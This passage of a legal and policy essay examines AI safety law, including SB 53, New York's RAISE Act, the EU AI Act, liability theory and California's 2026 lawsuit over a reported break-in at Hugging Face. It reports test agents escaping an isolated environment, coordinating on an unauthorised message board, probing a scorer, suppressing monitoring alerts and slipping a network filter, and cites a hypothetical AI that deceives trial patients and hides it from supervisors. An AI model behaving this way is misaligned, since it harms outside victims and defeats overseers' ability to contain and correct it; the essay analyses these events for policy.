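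No penalty under SB 53 had become public by December 2026. California sued OpenAI that November over the break-in at Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

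The law may still have made companies more careful in ways outsiders can't see. But most large developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before it passed, so the frameworks are poor evidence of its effect. Better evidence would be a company delaying a release because its framework requires a delay and violating the framework is now illegal. There is no public example of this yet.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

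New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies only to the largest frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty for a repeat violation to $3 million, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office is probably the most useful change, because officials who deal with the same companies every year are more likely to notice a missing test than a prosecutor who waits for a tip. The legislature's original version would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban.

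Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't require the company to use any. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. An auditor who could read a company's internal records might discover the skipped pathogen test without waiting for an employee to report it. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its plan will approve the company even if the plan is bad. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them, as in accounting.

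The European Union relies more on a regulator. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the EU's 2026 amendment left them in place.

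The AI Act defines systemic risk more loosely than either Californian bill defines catastrophe. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Yet since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. A loosely worded rule can therefore restrain a company more than a precise one, if a regulator has the staff and the will to apply it.

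### Bills in Congress

The state laws also remain in force only if Congress does not override them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that came up in Hunt's case. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule.

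Some members of Congress want stricter outside scrutiny than California's. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could demand the model's code, training data and parameters. As of October 2026, Congress had not enacted the bill, a national audit requirement or a general override of state AI laws.

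Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, because California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. If federal law overrode the state laws, the effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what replaced them. A federal law that required testing would be stronger than SB 53, but one that only overrode state laws would remove SB 53's duties without replacing them.

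Ordinary lawsuits are harder for Congress to block. The ban the House passed in 2025 made an exception for generally applicable laws, so a negligence claim might have survived it even though a statute written for frontier models would not. This is an advantage of Ellen's strategy, because he wanted to use existing laws.

### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has a more basic objection to laws of this kind. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that lawmakers make an important choice when they treat AI's harms as risks to manage. Regulators who take this approach tend to look for ways to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom consider whether people should use it at all. The approach works best on harms that experts can count and works poorly on others, such as the loss of dignity. It can also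 make political decisions look technical. If a company assesses its own system, it has a large say in what counts as a risk and how much risk is acceptable.

She also points out that risk regulation usually does nothing for people who have been injured, and that the versions governments use for AI lack the feedback that lawsuits provide. If a regulator approves a pressure cooker's latch and never hears from the woman it scalded, the regulator will keep approving the latch. The woman's lawsuit would uncover the company's records, warn other manufacturers, and let a jury disagree with the experts who thought the latch was safe enough.

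Much of this applies to SB 53. It is based on the assumption that companies will keep building frontier models, and it lets them set the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The preference for adoption may begin before anyone drafts a bill. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports by 18 state AI committees and found that the reports consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which they tended to cover briefly and vaguely.

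SB 53 still allows for feedback from lawsuits, because its duties add to those under other laws rather than replacing them. A family can still sue over a death, and it can use the company's published framework as evidence of what the company knew and promised. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, though a developer's safety staff can sue if the company silences them or retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The law gives people injured by a model better evidence but no new claim for damages.

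Kaminski's point about feedback also matters less as the harm gets larger. Biased hiring software may reject thousands of applicants, and early lawsuits can protect later applicants. But the first engineered pandemic could itself be the disaster everybody wanted to prevent. Her objection that risk regulation assumes that systems will be adopted is more serious here, because some systems perhaps shouldn't be used at all.

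### Medicines and reactors

Risk regulation can make a technology's adoption depend on approval. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through controlled trials, that the medicine is safe and works. A company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build a nuclear power plant and to operate it, and can now get both in one licence. In both industries, uncertainty about safety is a reason to refuse approval. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous may publish what it does know and release the model.

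The rules for medicines grew out of present harm. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. This history partly supports Ellen's view that concrete harms lead to action, but Congress responded by regulating future risk, and its rules covered drugs that had never hurt anybody.

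Nuclear power is a closer comparison for dangers that have not yet occurred. American regulators licensed commercial reactors for nearly two decades before a thorough estimate of the probability of a meltdown was published in 1975. Instead, they specified accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required designers to show that a reactor could withstand them. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to show that its model can't guide a novice through making a pathogen or break out of its test environment.

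Licensing would answer some of Kaminski's criticism. Drug companies still run and pay for their own trials, but the FDA reviews the plan before anyone takes the drug and examines the data afterwards, so the company can't choose the standard it has to meet. Lawsuits can also continue under licensing. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection sue over the drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved the label. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had blocked similar claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, because a statute on devices pre-empted them. The legislature can therefore decide whether licensing cuts off the feedback from lawsuits.

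The hardest part of licensing would be agreeing on the test. A drug trial measures whether a dose helps patients with a specific illness, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Wang and colleagues write that a model's scores on standard tests often have only a tenuous link to its performance on real tasks. With tests that poor, a licensing authority might have to either refuse every applicant or approve models on weak evidence.

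A law meant to prevent catastrophes would also have to act early, because a licence to sell a model comes too late if the model causes harm during training or testing. For the same reason, drug companies need clearance before their first human trial. The equivalent for AI would be permission to begin a large training run. SB 1047 came closer to this than SB 53 because its duties began before training, although developers would not have needed approval to start.

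Requiring permission before training could slow scaling directly, which Ellen wanted and SB 53 does not attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand for electricity and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain much of that gap, but few people doubt that regulation added to those costs. Delay also does harm when utilities burn coal instead, or when patients die waiting for a drug that works. Legislators would have to decide that the danger from AI is large enough to justify similar delays, and SB 53 passed partly because it did not require them to decide this.

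## The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

Even a licensing law would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the law had applied only to sales. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models, at least one of them unreleased, could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. According to OpenAI, no human had directed them to do so.

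OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

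METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This resembles the tampering with measurements that researchers fear could result from rewarding flattery in training.

Ten months earlier, a federal judge had dismissed Hunt's complaint because it described only things that "could" or "may" happen. The break-in shows that agents can leave a test and attack a stranger's computers without their developer knowing, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone. In 2025, a judge could reasonably have called such an attack speculative.

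### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face has the concrete injury that Ellen told campaigners to look for, but hacking law fits its case poorly. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission and lets victims sue for their losses. A prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the attack, and no public account describes such a person. The Act also expressly bars private suits over the negligent design of software.

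An ordinary negligence claim requires carelessness, not intent. But California courts rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost, and the state's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. Hugging Face might avoid this rule by showing damage to its property, but staff time spent cleaning up after an intruder looks a lot like financial loss.

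Attorneys general don't have these problems, because they can sue under their states' consumer-protection laws without having lost anything themselves.

### The states' letter and the federal inquiry

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 others began with a letter to OpenAI, sent by 3 August. It asked the company to keep its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* describes the risk to their states as "imminent". Plaintiffs seeking an injunction must show that harm is imminent, which Hunt could not do.

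OpenAI could legally ignore the letter, although a judge might later hold that against the company if records disappeared. The states' legal theory also had a gap, because consumer-protection laws mostly cover what companies sell and what they tell customers, and nobody had bought the model in the test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* avoids this problem by stating that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which is misleading because the agents escaped from a test.

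The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes the inquiry as a response to the break-in and notes that such investigations can take years. But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, a September 2026 Axios article, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If that is right, the break-in did not cause the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to investigate.

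### Agents in the October lawsuits

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October focused mostly on children and chatbots but added claims about agents. Five of them (Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) had signed the August letter. They cited OpenAI's admissions about the break-in, and Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

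Arkansas asked for the most far-reaching order, a halt to "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", as quoted in Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. This is close to what Hunt wanted, and it could slow scaling considerably, because a developer that can't test a model will struggle to improve or release it.

An Arkansas judge may hesitate to grant the order. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would surely argue that an Arkansas court can protect the state's consumers but can't run a laboratory in another state. The judge would also have to decide what counts as adequate. If the order covered only tests that affect Arkansas, OpenAI could comply without changing much, just as it could have complied in Hawaii by switching ChatGPT off there.

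California does not have the same problem with distance. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and on 1 October announced a subpoena for details of OpenAI's security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's controlling foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court.

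### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers much more than competition between companies. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can win by proving any one of the three.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the state relies on a hacking statute, it faces the same problem as Hugging Face, because such statutes generally require someone to have acted knowingly. The law has not settled whether a company knowingly does what its agents do when no employee is watching, so a judge would have to decide.

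Unfairness is a looser standard. California courts have applied several versions of it, and one common version weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI ran the test unfairly without finding a statute on the testing of AI models, but OpenAI also has more room to argue that it had no notice of what was prohibited.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who believed a false statement and lost money. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its internal policies. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That admission probably makes fraud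 the easiest part of the case to prove, provided the state can identify specific statements that were untrue when OpenAI made them.

But deception is also the easiest problem for OpenAI to fix without changing its tests, because it could promise less. If the state wants a remedy that changes the tests themselves, it also needs its claims about OpenAI's conduct.

### The gunpowder problem

To prove public nuisance in California, the state must show that OpenAI created or helped create a harmful condition, that the condition affects a considerable number of people, and that the interference with their rights is substantial and unreasonable.

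Causation is easier to prove here than in any of the chatbot suits. OpenAI built the models, chose the environment and started the test. No user asked for the attack, and no other company stood between OpenAI and the victim, so OpenAI can't blame a user or an intermediary.

It is harder for the state to show that many people were affected. Hugging Face is one company. The state lists other victims, including databases of code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and it argues that anything connected to the internet could be harmed next. But most Californians have suffered nothing so far, so a judge who requires actual harm to a considerable number of them may find the claim too early.

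In *Rex v. Taylor* (1742), an English court let a nuisance case go ahead against a man who kept large quantities of gunpowder near a church and houses. No explosion was necessary, because the danger to the neighbours was itself the nuisance. If a court takes the same view of testing hacking agents behind a weak barrier, ordinary law can address a future risk, as long as the dangerous activity is happening now. This would undermine Ellen's division between present harm and future risk, though it would help his strategy.

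The comparison is limited because gunpowder behaves in a known way, and the danger of storing it next to a church is obvious. OpenAI can also reply that its tests are useful, unlike a private hoard of gunpowder. To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, often with its usual safeguards off. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test for dangers of this kind. The state objects only to unsafe testing, but a carelessly worded order could lead a company to run fewer tests and know less about its own models.

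Courts have also disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

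Bonta's suit requires a smaller extension of public nuisance law than either of those cases, because it concerns an activity under OpenAI's control rather than a product in other people's hands. The Florida Attorney General's claim, filed in June, is closer to the one that failed in Oklahoma because it asks a court to treat ChatGPT itself as a public nuisance. OpenAI objected to Hunt's nuisance claim on the grounds that the harm was only potential and the product was lawful. That objection doesn't fit an attack that has already happened during a test.

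### Whether OpenAI should have expected it

Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, that it knew its models behaved unpredictably, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. Myrow reports that one of OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

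The best evidence against him may come from Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Delangue called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". He thought it was the first time something so autonomous had done anything like it. OpenAI can use this to argue that nobody could have been expected to plan for such an attack.

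If OpenAI knew about the Australian portal before the July test, it went ahead despite a warning. If it found out only when it searched its records afterwards, the June incident is evidence of poor monitoring but not of a warning that OpenAI ignored. Internal documents would probably show when OpenAI found out, but Bonta says the company has refused to hand over enough of them. By his account, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

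California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Neither the caption of Bonta's complaint nor press accounts of his two counts mention SB 53. He might still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, without suing separately under the statute.

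SB 53, a law written for catastrophic AI risk, did not require a report of an event that closely resembled the ones its drafters feared, while much older and more general laws gave the state a case. This is some of the best evidence for Ellen's preference for existing law, but it is stronger evidence of SB 53's narrowness than of a problem with laws on future risk in general. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, and Wiener thinks choosing the narrower bill was a mistake. In August even OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

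### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. Bonta has since described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents, which could give the impression that there were 80 similar attacks.

IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could be as minor as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach, though some were clearly worse. Bonta alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell whether 80 is a high rate without knowing what the company counted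 or how many tests it ran, and a developer that looked less carefully would have reported fewer incidents.

Even for 80 losses of control, the basic penalty would be small for the two companies. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control is one violation and both companies are responsible for all of them, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), but even that would bring the total to only $1.6 million.

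A different way of counting changes the total enormously:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety statement, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last row is only an illustration, but California courts have counted violations in a similar way. In a case Johnson & Johnson lost there over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted misleading communications individually and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. An appeal court upheld about $302 million in 2022, or roughly 240,000 violations. Judges can set each penalty below the maximum, and they consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how much the defendant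 can afford.

OpenAI's statements about safety could cost it far more than the escapes, because a statement reaches many people while an escape may affect only one server. A company that said nothing about its tests would face much less liability under this law, which gives companies a reason to stay silent unless another law requires them to speak.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits will be difficult to identify, since OpenAI earns nothing from a model it is testing until it releases that model. Hugging Face is unlikely to get much, because restoring money means returning what OpenAI took from people, and Hugging Face paid it nothing.

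### What a judge could order

The injunction therefore matters more than the basic penalty. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These measures would apply to models before release, when the age checks and parental controls that followed the chatbot suits have no effect. They also directly address the risk of catastrophe, because a developer that can't keep an agent inside a test environment is unlikely to contain a more dangerous one.

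Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over evidence during discovery. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Garcia's suit did settle, and the public learned little about what the companies had agreed to change.

OpenAI will probably argue that it has already done what the state wants. It called the attack a "warning shot", promised more isolated test environments, and said it would spend much more on stepping in quickly when agents misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reported. Spokesman Drew Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

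A judge who believed all this might see no need for an injunction, since the plaintiff in *Lyons* failed to get one because he had not shown that the harm was likely to recur. The state is in a much stronger position, partly because of the 80 incidents and partly because of two later disclosures by OpenAI, both of which Bonta cites. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

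But that research is a problem for Bonta's remedy too. If supervision gets harder as models improve, a judge who orders adequate monitoring may be ordering something OpenAI doesn't know how to provide. The judge could accept whatever monitoring is available, which might not be enough, or forbid tests until something better exists, which would amount to a pause on new models. Ellen would welcome a pause, but California judges can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when it would draw them into complex policy that a legislature or agency should handle. A judge asked to pause frontier models would consider declining for that reason.

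A narrower order is more realistic. The court could require OpenAI to keep test environments off the internet, have staff watch the most dangerous tests as they run, report every escape to the state, and pay an outside expert to check its compliance. OpenAI could do all of this without solving the general problem of controlling AI. These measures would not slow training much, and a clever enough system might still escape.

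### OpenAI's complaint about being singled out

Pusateri complained that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found. He has a point about the facts, since NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have. Bonta was also examining Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may not be the only defendant for long.

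The defence that every laboratory has trouble containing its agents is legally weak. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, and a California judge weighing unfairness or nuisance does not have to follow it, but the reasoning carries over. A problem shared by every laboratory is a reason to regulate them all.

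The complaint is stronger as an objection to lawsuits in general. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, while a statute would cover every developer from the same day. Under an injunction, rivals could go on testing as before while OpenAI paid for better containment, though they might copy it to avoid being sued next. OpenAI made a similar point against Hunt.

Days before Bonta sued, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together and asked for a halt to further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report relaying a MediaPost article. Suing all four companies deals with the objection about rivals. But a halt to all development is far more than any court has ordered, and private groups may have to show their own injury, as Hunt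 did.

As of late November 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance.

### Who deserves credit for the pauses

OpenAI did slow down in 2026, which no copyright or pollution suit had managed to make a frontier developer do. The order of events makes it difficult to credit the lawsuits:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decisions | Government action |
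|---|---|---|
| By 3 August | | 15 attorneys general ask OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 7 August | Pauses internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, that doesn't meet new controls | |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned training run of this kind | |
| September | Pauses most training and testing that lets its most capable models use tools | California opens an investigation |
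| 1 October | | California announces a subpoena |
| 14 October | | Eight states sue |
| 16 November | | California sues |

In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for doing well at tasks. The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

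Both pauses came before the eight states and California sued, so those suits can't have caused them, although the fear of being sued may have contributed. The states' letter was public before OpenAI announced either pause, and a company that expects to face 15 attorneys general has a good reason to look careful. But OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the courts. It had just discovered that it could lose control of hundreds of agents without noticing, and training more capable ones in the same environment would have risked another attack. The September pause followed a new failure more closely than it followed any legal step.

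If delay is valuable, as Ellen believes, the pauses were welcome but short. Two weeks is about half the delay a developer would face from losing a tenth of its computing power, if that power were growing 4.5-fold a year. The August pause also covered only part of OpenAI's training. It is unclear whether the slowdown made development safer, as Engadget noted in October.

OpenAI chose when to pause and what to pause. In September it said it would resume training once it was confident that it had more safeguards in place, which leaves the company to judge its own readiness. If Bonta wins an injunction, a judge could ask for evidence before a test resumes and punish OpenAI for running it too soon. Bonta would have found it harder to seek an injunction before the break-in in July 2026, because he would have had to persuade a court that the barriers around OpenAI's test environment were weak before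 anything had got through them.

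## When stopping small harms also prevents large ones

California could sue OpenAI because the break-in did limited damage and left both the company and the courts in place. A catastrophe might leave no defendant able to pay, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained how this weakens liability in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984.

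Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points. Liability works well when a company understands a danger better than any official does, because the company can choose the precautions that suit it. It works badly when the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue, because the company has reason to ignore part of that harm. The fourth point is the cost of running each system. Shavell thought American law broadly fitted this pattern, since it left everyday accidents mainly to liability and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment.

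Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the same ideas into equations. A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society would like the company to minimise the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a company with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*, and its victims sue with only some probability *s*. A company that cares only about its own costs therefore minimises

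*x* + *p*(*x*) × *s* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

For example, a factory worth $1 million that could do $10 million of damage will take the precautions that suit a $1 million accident. If only half of its victims would sue, it will take the precautions that suit a $500,000 accident.

The gap is much wider for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion builds a system with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100 trillion of harm. Society should be willing to spend up to $100 million to remove that risk, but the expected loss to the developer's owners is only $500,000. The owners might also die in the catastrophe, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would still be weighing only their own lives.

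A regulator can require a precaution whatever the company is worth. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. If companies could pay for most of the harm, combining regulation with liability works best. The regulator sets a lower minimum than it would alone, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies could pay for very little of the harm, or would probably not be sued, liability adds nothing to regulation.

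By this reasoning, preventing extinction is a job for regulation. But each company in the model can cause only one size of accident, whereas a real company that fears lawsuits over small accidents may take precautions that also prevent a huge one. Ellen's argument depends on this effect, and so does a more precise proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

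Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe. He would therefore make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it has been risking a catastrophe, by adding punitive damages to the ordinary compensation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, and they sue. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

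That figure is high enough only if the accident was certain to happen. A company chooses its precautions in advance, and if the accident had a 1 percent chance of happening, a $2 billion award would cost the company only $20 million on average. To make up for this, the award has to be larger when the accident is less likely. If *p* is the probability of an accident the company can pay for, *q* is the probability of a catastrophe it can't pay for, and *U* is the cost of the catastrophe, then

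award = *qU* / *p*

Suppose *p* is 1 percent, *q* is one in a million and *U* is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, and the award is $10 billion. With a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion, the company expects to pay $100 million, so its incentive to take precautions matches the expected cost of the catastrophe.

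The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. A plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, which is *qU* in the simple case. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *CT* is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause. If only one accident is possible, *CT* equals *p* × *CP*, and the formula becomes *qU* / *p*.

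The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average for all the compensable injuries. Suppose the clinical-trial system deceived some patients and accidentally mixed up the records of others, and both groups suffered equally. If *EP* is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mix-up, the deceived patients would receive five times as much. This seems right, because a system that deceives people is more worrying than one that mixes up their records.

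Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but then, inconsistently, suggests that a jury could estimate it by counting the harm the system has actually done. A jury that did this would leave out the division by *p*. In the example with a 1 percent chance of an accident, the award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and the company would expect to pay $1 million for a risk that costs everyone else $100 million.

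### What American law would have to change

Weil also wants strict liability, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and for a frontier model there may be no known precaution that would have worked. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, on AXRP, he compares such a case to one against a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he should have stayed at home. Similarly, a court in a negligence case wouldn't ask whether a developer should have built its model at all.

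Courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI should count as one too. Judges could treat it that way without changing the underlying rule, though Weil doesn't expect them to unless they become much more worried about AI.

Punitive damages would require a bigger change. American courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness, which an ordinary design failure doesn't show. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of 145 times the ordinary damages and suggested that few awards of ten times or more would be lawful. In Weil's clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages.

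Weil wants juries to consider harm that might have happened, and one older decision supports him. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award to a company that had lost $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the company millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court stressed that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. This is a problem for Weil's proposal because nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

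Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. A statute could also set the rule before any accident happened, giving companies fair warning and time to take precautions. He was still presenting the idea in a talk at Harvard in February 2026, according to a Harvard College event listing (2026).

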